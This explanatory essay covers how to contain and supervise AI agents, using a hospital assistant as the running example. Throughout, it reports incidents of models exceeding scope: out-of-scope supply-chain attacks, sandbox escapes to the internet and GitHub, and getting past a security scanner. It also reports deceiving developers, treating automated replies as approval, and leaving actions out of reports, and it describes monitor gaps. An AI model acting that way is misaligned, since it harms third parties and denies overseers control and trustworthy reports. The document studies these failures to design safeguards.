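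### What happens when the limit is only an instruction

Instructions do help. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions for when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. To provoke mistakes, it tested the policy in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Share of test runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
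|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. None of these three rates reached zero for either model. Because OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, the rates don't predict how often these mistakes happen in ordinary use.

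The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found more serious failures when it tested Astra before release in a simulated security exercise that limited what the model was allowed to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

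Help Net Security adds that AISI then tried stricter instructions, which named the local systems Astra could attack and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague wording can't explain all of the failures. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

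Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is a serious problem for a limit that the model enforces on itself, as in Schulman's proposal, because the model also decides what counts as approval. An approval gate would have stayed closed, because only a person's approval of that particular action opens it. Likewise, an out-of-office message from the pharmacist should not open the hospital's gate.

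AISI obtained these results in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block Astra's cyberattacks switched off. The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which AISI considers the main limitation. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because Claude attacked real companies in Irregular's tests while it believed it was in a simulation. AISI thinks Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation. AISI has also had an incident of its own. Summaries on its website describe AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack.

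The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warned that this didn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and AISI's results justified the warning. A supervisor who chose between the models using either test alone could have picked the wrong one for the job.

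OpenAI had similar trouble with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

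Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the scope problem in more detail. The model could continue a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing its work instead of stopping early, as less persistent models do. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. A written rule can also be an obstacle to finishing a task, so training a model to be persistent may also train it to disregard instructions.

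In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Anyone who relies on such a report to check whether an agent stayed within its permissions could easily miss a breach.

OpenAI used a disconnect for its own training runs. It paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

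### Permissions inside a hard boundary

Cutting off access is practical in training, but the hospital needs its pharmacy link, so it can put permission rules inside a hard boundary instead. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. In Codex, the sandbox mode determines which files and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines which actions need a person's approval.

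The boundary and the permission rules make up for each other's weaknesses. The boundary holds even if the model ignores its instructions or a rule fails to recognise a command. It also lets the supervisor drop prompts for harmless work, so people are less tired when they review the requests that matter. Anthropic lets users turn off Claude Code's permission prompts entirely, but tells them to do this only in an isolated environment where Claude Code can't cause damage. The permission rules deal with harmful actions that the boundary has to allow, such as sending the correct pharmacy a prescription with the wrong dose.

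In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and any programs they start. Claude's built-in tool for reading files is subject only to the permission rules. An engineer who wants to keep Claude away from patient records therefore has to block them in both the sandbox and the permission rules. Sandboxes can also fail, and AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

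In a combined design at the hospital, the firewall could let the assistant's server connect only to the approval gate, and let the gate connect only to the twelve pharmacies on the allowlist. The gate would run on a separate machine and hold the pharmacy link's passwords, which the assistant would never see. It would pass stock queries automatically, refuse any that name a patient, and hold every dose change for a pharmacist, who would have to enter the drug, dose and frequency from the patient's record before approving it. Each approval would cover one message and expire at the end of her shift. Only the engineer would be able to change the firewall.

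If the assistant writes the methotrexate order, the gate holds it, and the pharmacist has a good chance of noticing the "once a week" in the record. If she approves the order anyway, the firewall won't stop it, because the pharmacy is on the list, but the mistake affects one prescription. If the assistant tries to send patient records to an unknown address, it has no route there, whatever its instructions were. If it persuades the pharmacist to approve a message to a thirteenth pharmacy, the firewall still blocks the message.

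## Tightening and loosening restrictions in stages

When the hospital first switches on its assistant, the supervisor has a firewall and an approval gate but no record of how the assistant behaves. Before the hospital loosens any restriction, somebody has to decide what the stages are, how much evidence justifies each change, and when to reverse it.

### Yampolskiy's levels of communication

Yampolskiy's 2011 protocol ranks levels of communication by how much information passes between a confined AI and the people outside. The cautious approach is to start at the strictest level and move to looser ones as the evidence supports it.

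If the restrictions start too strict, the hospital loses a few weeks of usefulness, but a system that starts too loose may do something that no later restriction can reverse. A strict start also makes failures easier to trace. If the assistant has only one open channel when something goes wrong, the engineer knows to check that channel.

Restrictions that are strict enough for one system may be too loose for a more capable one. *The AGI Containment Problem* therefore bases the choice of restrictions on how intelligent the developers think the system might be. It argues that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence shouldn't have two-way conversations with people, and that above a higher level even its log files need careful handling. The paper doesn't say how to tell when a system has reached either level. Current models can already out-argue champion debaters, so the first level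 may not be far off.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) instead grades containment by how much cost and inconvenience developers will tolerate.

| Grade | What developers will tolerate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Almost no cost or inconvenience | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
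| Medium | Modest costs, within the same order of magnitude as before | Live outside supervision, tested with drills; specialised hardware; keeping the system from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe handicaps, in return for strong theoretical grounds to think that even a superintelligent system couldn't get out | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order; running the whole system in encrypted form; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

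Slides for the earlier paper describe the attitude behind light containment from a developer's point of view: we'll use your software "as long as it doesn't get in the way".

These grades are partly a prediction. Babcock and colleagues expected teams that didn't think they were close to human-level AI to accept only light containment. They also expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any team that used it would fall behind. OpenAI's practice in 2026 roughly fits this prediction. The sandboxes its models escaped from were light containment, and the monitoring it has since added uses computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored, which is a medium-sized burden.

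The hospital needs both scales because Yampolskiy's levels describe how much the assistant can send, but the staff also have to be willing to work within those limits. Babcock and colleagues worried that if containment became too hard to use, a researcher would break something critical to get around it. Similarly, a nurse who finds the strictest stage unbearable might paste patient records into a public chatbot instead. In that case, a slightly looser stage that she was willing to use would have been safer.

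### A ladder for the hospital assistant

The hospital could use four stages:

| Stage | Permitted answers | Open channels | Evidence needed to move on | Event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed lists and dose templates, which staff check against the record | None | 300 answers in a row without a serious error, and a correct answer to every planted dangerous case | A serious error: staff stop using the assistant until someone finds the cause |
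| 2 | Free text, including draft letters that a doctor corrects and sends | Pharmacy link, for up to 120 messages a day, each approved by a pharmacist | 3,000 stock queries in a row that needed no correction; the pharmacist stops at least 95 of 100 planted errors | A harmful message gets past the pharmacist: back to stage 1 |
| 3 | As in stage 2 | Stock queries go out without review; all prescriptions wait for a pharmacist | 3,000 repeat prescriptions in a row that matched the patient's record; no failures in a daily sample of stock queries | A stock query names a patient, or a pharmacy reports a message that makes no sense: back to stage 2 |
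| 4 | As in stage 2 | Unchanged repeat prescriptions also go out without review, once software has matched them to the record; new drugs and changed doses still wait | None, as this is the loosest stage | A repeat prescription goes out with the wrong drug or dose: back to stage 3 |

The pharmacist's time limits stage 2 to 120 messages a day, which take four hours at two minutes each. At that rate, the 3,000 stock queries take at least 25 days.

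No stage lets the assistant change a dose by itself. If the hospital changes three doses a day, collecting 300 examples would take 100 days. Even if all 300 were correct, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or roughly one wrong dose a month.

Two events should override the table. If the assistant tries to get around a restriction, it should return to stage 1 from any stage, because the evidence for every later stage is valid only if it wasn't doing this. If the vendor replaces the model, the assistant should also return to stage 1, because the old evidence is about a different system. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved for exceeding its authorised scope.

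### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the assistant completes 300 supervised runs without a failure, where a run is a single action such as sending one message. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system that fails 1% of the time would therefore complete 300 runs without a failure only about one time in 20. The 300 runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

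Three hundred runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate just below 1%, which would mean almost 100 failures daily for a system taking 10,000 actions a day. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 55% chance of passing all 300 runs, and at that volume it would fail about 20 times a day.

A useful shortcut is that *n* clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 10,000 actions | Time to check the runs, at two minutes each |
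|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 hours |

If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 475 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests using a dangerous system fewer times instead of trying to make it almost perfect. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, 1,000 questions have about a 90% chance of causing none. This could suit an oracle that answers a few very important questions, but the hospital's assistant would reach 1,000 actions in less than two and a half hours. Establishing the 1 in 10,000 figure by testing alone would also take about 30,000 runs without such an error, thirty times the number of planned uses.

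### Assumptions behind the 1% limit

The 1% limit depends on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent and equally likely to fail.** Suppose the 300 runs are 30 near-copies of each of 10 questions, and the assistant gets every copy of a question right or every copy wrong. Then they are worth only 10 runs, and the limit is 26%.
- **The runs resemble the later work.** If orders for drugs like methotrexate make up 1 in 1,000 messages, there is a 74% chance that 300 random messages won't include any. This is why stage 1 also requires planted cases.
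- **Whoever checks the runs notices every failure.** A checker who misses 20% of failures raises the limit to about 1.25%.
- **The system behaves the same when people watch it less closely.**

The hospital can deal with the first three by designing a better trial. More runs don't help with the last one, because a system that behaves well only under supervision would pass 30,000 supervised runs as easily as 300. Babcock and colleagues expected that an unsafe human-level AI would probably try to falsify tests to make researchers think it was safe.

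This assumption can fail even if the system isn't deceptive. At stage 2, a pharmacist corrects a badly worded stock query before it goes out, so the assistant never has to deal with a confused pharmacy. When it has to deal with one at stage 3, nobody has seen how it responds.

The best remedy is to keep checking after loosening a restriction. The pharmacist could read a random 100 of each day's 10,000 messages, chosen after they are sent so that the assistant can't tell which she will read. If the assistant began to fail 1% of the time, she would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within three days, assuming she recognised it. By then, about 300 bad messages would have reached pharmacies. That delay is acceptable for stock queries but not for changed doses.

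### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI loosened, tightened and then loosened again its restrictions on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the company gave the model to a limited group of its staff and monitored the model's behavior. The model then misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

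In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model's sandbox blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

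OpenAI withdrew access. Before restoring it, the company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole session and can pause it for the user to review.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and says it saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

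Replaying real failures tests the fix against things the model has done. But the set was small, and the post doesn't give its size. Even 30 replays without a serious miss would only rule out a miss rate above about 10%. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always attempt the same thing when replayed.

Some of the severity ratings also look too low. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. The hospital should rate a near miss by what would have happened if the action had succeeded.

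OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Staged restrictions have to cover test systems too, because the hospital's engineer will probably test new versions of the assistant on a machine with the same network access.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company relaxed this restriction. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided individually which remaining workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

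A second reason for caution came on August 7, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI therefore tightened restrictions before it had confirmed the danger. Loosening them took longer. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority, and the company's largest planned training run restarted only on August 28.

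The September pause was broader. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says it covered all training, evaluation and tool use with those models. It began on September 20, after another model got online.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed at a stricter stage than before the pause, with the models cut off from the internet.

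The drill was a better test than waiting for another accident, but OpenAI drew only a limited conclusion from it. In the statement The Tribune quotes, the company says only that it found no easy way onto the internet that agents could also have hidden from its monitors. There may still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

There is less outside evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

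Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said a general pause for its most capable models wouldn't be required if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed. These positions are compatible, since a company can close its riskiest environments and keep training in the others, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's judgement of which environments are risky.

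### The tiered release of Astra

OpenAI released Astra with different restrictions for different users at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. Approved security teams would get them later through Daybreak Blue, while everyone else got the version that refuses such work. OpenAI started strict, and said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

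The hospital could do the same by giving free-text answers to a few senior doctors while the other staff stay at stage 1. It would learn from real use, and any mistakes would reach fewer people. But what it learns from senior doctors wouldn't fully apply to junior staff, who ask different questions and may miss errors that a senior doctor would catch.

Critics object that a staged release is still an experiment on the outside world. In Fortune (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, warns that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities "before being fully mitigated". The GitHub post supports his point, because it reached the public even though the deployment was limited to OpenAI's own staff. But the alternative is to rely on tests alone, and tests had missed the problem. His objection is strongest where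 one failure would be catastrophic, because nobody could learn from it and try again.

OpenAI also didn't say in its announcement of the tiers what result would justify moving from one to the next. The company has a commercial reason to move quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

### Pressure to relax limits without new evidence

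Competition adds to this pressure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made delaying a model more expensive.

The hospital has no rival in that sense, but its staff will complain about waiting for approvals, and after a quiet month somebody will say that the assistant has proved itself. A quiet month is evidence only if people were checking the assistant's messages. If nobody read them, the month adds no runs to the count, however many the assistant sent. False alarms can also weaken restrictions. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may ignore or disable an automatic shutdown that seems to go off for no reason.

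A supervisor can also relax the limits while appearing to follow the rules. Suppose the hospital requires 300 clean runs and restarts the count after each failure without fixing anything. A system that fails 1% of the time will pass after an average of about 1,940 runs. At 120 runs a day, that takes about 16 days, and the supervisor can then truthfully report that the last 300 runs were clean.

The written policies of AI companies leave plenty of room for this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major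 steps like pausing development.

Several also measured their risk against their competitors'. If every company may loosen its limits because another has, all of them can end up with looser limits without anyone having learned anything new about safety. The scores measure companies' written policies, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. They also depend on the assessors' judgement and predate the pauses of 2026.

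### Fixed criteria, outside review and automatic expiry

The most direct answer is to write down the criteria before the trial begins. The hospital should specify in its table what counts as a failure, who counts failures, and what happens to the count after each one. To stop the restarting trick, the supervisor could allow a new count only after finding and fixing the cause of the failure, and require the final report to list every earlier attempt. Anyone who wants easier criteria could propose them, with reasons, for the next trial but not the current one.

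OpenAI's slowdown in August is some evidence that advance commitments can work. Its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the company delayed Astra when it thought Astra might have reached that level. But nobody can list every failure in advance, as the long-running model showed. Written criteria should therefore set the minimum evidence for loosening restrictions, and the supervisor should stay free to tighten them for reasons the criteria don't cover.

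Outside review helps because the people who want a looser stage are often the ones judging the evidence. The hospital could ask a pharmacist from another hospital to count the failures again and read a sample of the messages. She should also be able to delay the change until she has checked any fixes. OpenAI resumed training before METR and Redwood had done that check. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero even for internal audit.

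With automatic expiry, a looser stage ends on a set date unless somebody renews it with new evidence. If the hospital's permission for stage 3 lasts 90 days, the gate returns to stage 2 on the 91st. The daily sample of 100 messages can supply the evidence for renewal. If the pharmacist checks 9,000 messages over the 90 days and finds no failures, that is enough to rule out more than about three failures a day among 10,000 messages, given the same assumptions as before.

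Renewing a permission that expires could become as automatic as approving a permission prompt. By the time the permission runs out, the hospital may be sending thousands of stock queries a day, and at stage 2 the pharmacist can approve only 120. If the permission lapsed, staff would have to phone the pharmacies again, so everyone would want it renewed. The gate could block renewal unless the engineer attaches the sample results, and the expiry date should fall on an ordinary weekday, with a few weeks' warning, so that letting the permission lapse is a realistic choice.

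## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

If the hospital lets a permission lapse, staff have to phone the pharmacies again the next morning. Restrictions can make a system's answers worse, make some tasks impossible, slow others down and take up staff time. The supervisor should measure these four effects separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another. Adding a second reviewer, for example, may shorten the wait for approvals but doubles the reviewing labour the hospital has to pay for.

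### Worse answers

Researchers disagree about whether fixed formats make language models reason less well. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several fixed formats on five models. The main format was JSON, which puts each part of an answer under its own label, in this case the reasoning and the final answer.

On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got 75% right in free text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49% when the prompt also specified the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the labels. Much of that fall may reflect broken punctuation rather than bad arithmetic, because software couldn't read 60% of its JSON answers. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. But fixed formats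 often improved results when the task was to choose from a list, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, a company that builds tools for structured output, so he had an interest in the result, but his criticisms are specific. One of the worst JSON scores came from a prompt that told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or describing the format. Tam and colleagues also used a second language model to extract the final answers. On one set of recorded free-text answers, Kurt raised the accuracy from 35% to 61% by changing only the extraction method.

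Kurt found that, with better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks when a format was enforced. The largest gain was 4 percentage points, or six questions on a 150-question test, so this is stronger evidence that the format did no harm than that it helped.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, got similar results with the same model, then tried GPT-4o-mini. On two of the tasks the format made little difference. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, the model scored 95% in free text and 90% with an enforced format. When the prompt included three worked examples, it scored 93% in free text and 66% with the format. The original study had flaws, but its conclusion still held for some combinations of model, task and prompt.

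*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, testing ten models with four formats. The six open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from asking. The formatted answers were usually shorter, and models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format changed its length a lot.

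Three newer commercial models scored as well or nearly as well when Lee and colleagues asked them to use a format. But when an XML format was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This did not happen with JSON.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) gives a proof that a mask can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. This is because the probability the mask takes from forbidden tokens goes to the permitted ones. Suppose that without the mask, a model answers correctly 60% of the time and breaks the format with its first token 20% of the time. With the mask, it answers correctly 60% / 0.8 = 75% of the time.

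In tests on eleven open models, enforcing the format matched or beat free decoding when both used the same prompt and format. The gains were largest, at up to 17.4%, when the format also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters for a four-letter answer.

The proof is less reassuring about safety than about accuracy. In the earlier example with two permitted answers, the mask left the chance of "stop" at 40% but raised the chance of "continue at half dose" from 3% to 60%. If "stop" is correct, accuracy hasn't changed, but every error is now a permitted answer that reaches the nurse, whereas most errors without the mask were a forbidden answer that software could have rejected. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the same danger in small models as "wrong answer, valid schema". *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives an example in which a mask forbids a comma in a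 number, causing the model to write the wrong number, 890000.

The most recent results still conflict:

| Source | Models | Effect of asking for a format | Further effect of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models | About −4 points on average | About −2 points on average |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) | Three commercial models | Not measured | −0.7 to +3.3 points |
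| Nguyen and colleagues | Eleven open models | Reasoning inside JSON often did worse than free reasoning | No loss, and gains of up to 17.4% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) | Three open models | −5.7 to +3.4 points | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points |

The 25-point loss on Llama 3.1 8B seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. This may be because their proof holds the reasoning fixed, whereas a mask that covers the whole response can change the reasoning too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) supports the idea that models mainly need room to reason. GPT-4o-mini scored only 10% on hard maths problems when it had to reply through a function call, which in practice left no space for working. Its typical response shrank from 752 tokens to 328. With a looser JSON setting, the loss was 9 points, which could be due to chance.

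The hospital can avoid most of this loss by letting the assistant reason freely and enforcing the format only on the final answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The two-call method roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that switches to the fixed format partway through a single response, and it added fewer than 15 tokens.

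Letting the system reason freely doesn't weaken the limit on what its answers can carry, provided the reasoning never reaches the user. But the fixed delay that closes the timing channel must then be long enough for the longest reasoning.

### Tasks that become impossible

Restricting the output format may lower accuracy by a few points, but closing a channel makes whole tasks impossible. Without the pharmacy link, the assistant can't find out whether a particular pharmacy has a drug today, however capable the model is.

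To measure the loss in usefulness, the supervisor has to give the same model the same tasks and change only the restriction. OpenAI came close to this in its exploit-writing tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model scored 2.4% under the stricter setting and 92% under the looser one. But the settings differed in which answers they permitted, not in which tools the model could use. OpenAI also meant to block these tasks, so the results show how large the loss can be but not how much a typical user loses.

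Across the hospital's four stages, only the move from stage 1 to stage 2 adds new kinds of task, because the assistant gains free text and the pharmacy link. Stages 3 and 4 allow the same kinds of message with less waiting and less work for the pharmacist. The supervisor should therefore expect most complaints about missing abilities at stage 1 and about slowness at stage 2.

Closing a channel can also cause new errors. An assistant that can't check stock may guess, and a nurse may not notice. An impossible request may lead an agent to test its boundaries, as unsolvable tasks may have done in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The assistant needs a permitted way to report that a task requires a channel it doesn't have.

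The one-way link for stock lists would restore some of the lost tasks without reopening the channel. A classifier's wrongful refusals also reduce usefulness, though Anthropic's rate of at most 0.05% suggests they can be rare.

### Delay

An agent that has to wait for approval can spend much more time waiting than working. If a task has *n* steps, each step takes *t* seconds, a share *p* of the steps needs approval, and each approval takes *w* seconds on average, then

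total time = *n*(*t* + *pw*).

Suppose the assistant takes 50 steps of 20 seconds each to prepare a patient's discharge, and a pharmacist takes five minutes to respond to each approval request. Without approvals, the task takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If 20% of the steps need approval, it takes 50 × (20 + 0.2 × 300) = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Reducing the share to 4% cuts the total to 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

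| Steps that need approval | Total at 20 seconds a step | Total at 10 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 seconds | 500 seconds |
| 4% | 1,600 seconds | 1,100 seconds |
| 20% | 4,000 seconds | 3,500 seconds |
| All | 16,000 seconds | 15,500 seconds |

The last column shows why approvals become more frustrating as models get faster. A model that works twice as fast halves the time an unsupervised task takes, but cuts it by only an eighth when 20% of steps need approval. The hospital would gain far more by removing needless approvals, as Claude Code's allow rules and automatic checks do for programmers.

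The formula assumes that the assistant does nothing while it waits. If the assistant could submit all ten requests together, and the pharmacist could deal with them in the same five minutes, the task would take 1,300 seconds. But batching only works when later steps don't depend on earlier approvals, and a pharmacist who gets ten requests at once may read each one less carefully.

The wait also depends on the number of requests. A pharmacist who takes two minutes per message can handle 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from request to decision of 1/(30 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number arriving each hour. This is 4 minutes at 15 requests an hour and 20 minutes at 27. Requiring fewer approvals therefore reduces both *p* and *w*.

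At 15 requests an hour, the pharmacist has nothing to review for half of her shift. She can use that time only for work she can interrupt, so the hospital needs spare staff time to keep waits short. At night, a single request that waits eight hours for someone to arrive adds more delay than all the others in the table.

### Human labour

The best evidence on what happens when AI output grows faster than people's capacity to check it comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

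He and colleagues analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after that person started using AI tools, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Because developers started at different times, this comparison removes the effects of events shared by everybody, such as holidays or the announcement itself.

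The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The main estimate is that AI caused only part of this increase, multiplying a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that weren't clearly distinguishable from zero.

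The effect on reviewers is easier to see. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

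The company now handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before, so these shares mean that the number without any written human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. AI-labelled changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for author, size and month.

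The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so quality didn't visibly suffer. Some of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but reversals are a crude measure, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so the pressure on reviewers elsewhere may be lower.

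At stage 2, the hospital's pharmacist spends four hours a day reviewing 120 messages, or two minutes on each. Producing more messages costs almost nothing, but if their number grew as the pull requests did, to 372, reviewing them at the same pace would take more than 12 hours. If the hospital increased reviewing time by only half, to six hours, each message would get 58 seconds. The hospital would then have to hire more pharmacists, accept less thorough checks or let software take over part of the review, as the company did.

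### The pressure to loosen

Some people conclude that restrictions can't last because they make an AI less useful. An AI that can only answer yes or no is less useful than one that writes paragraphs, which is less useful than one that can act. Whoever loosens a restriction benefits immediately, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Competitors then have to follow or lose business, even if all of them would have preferred to keep the restriction.

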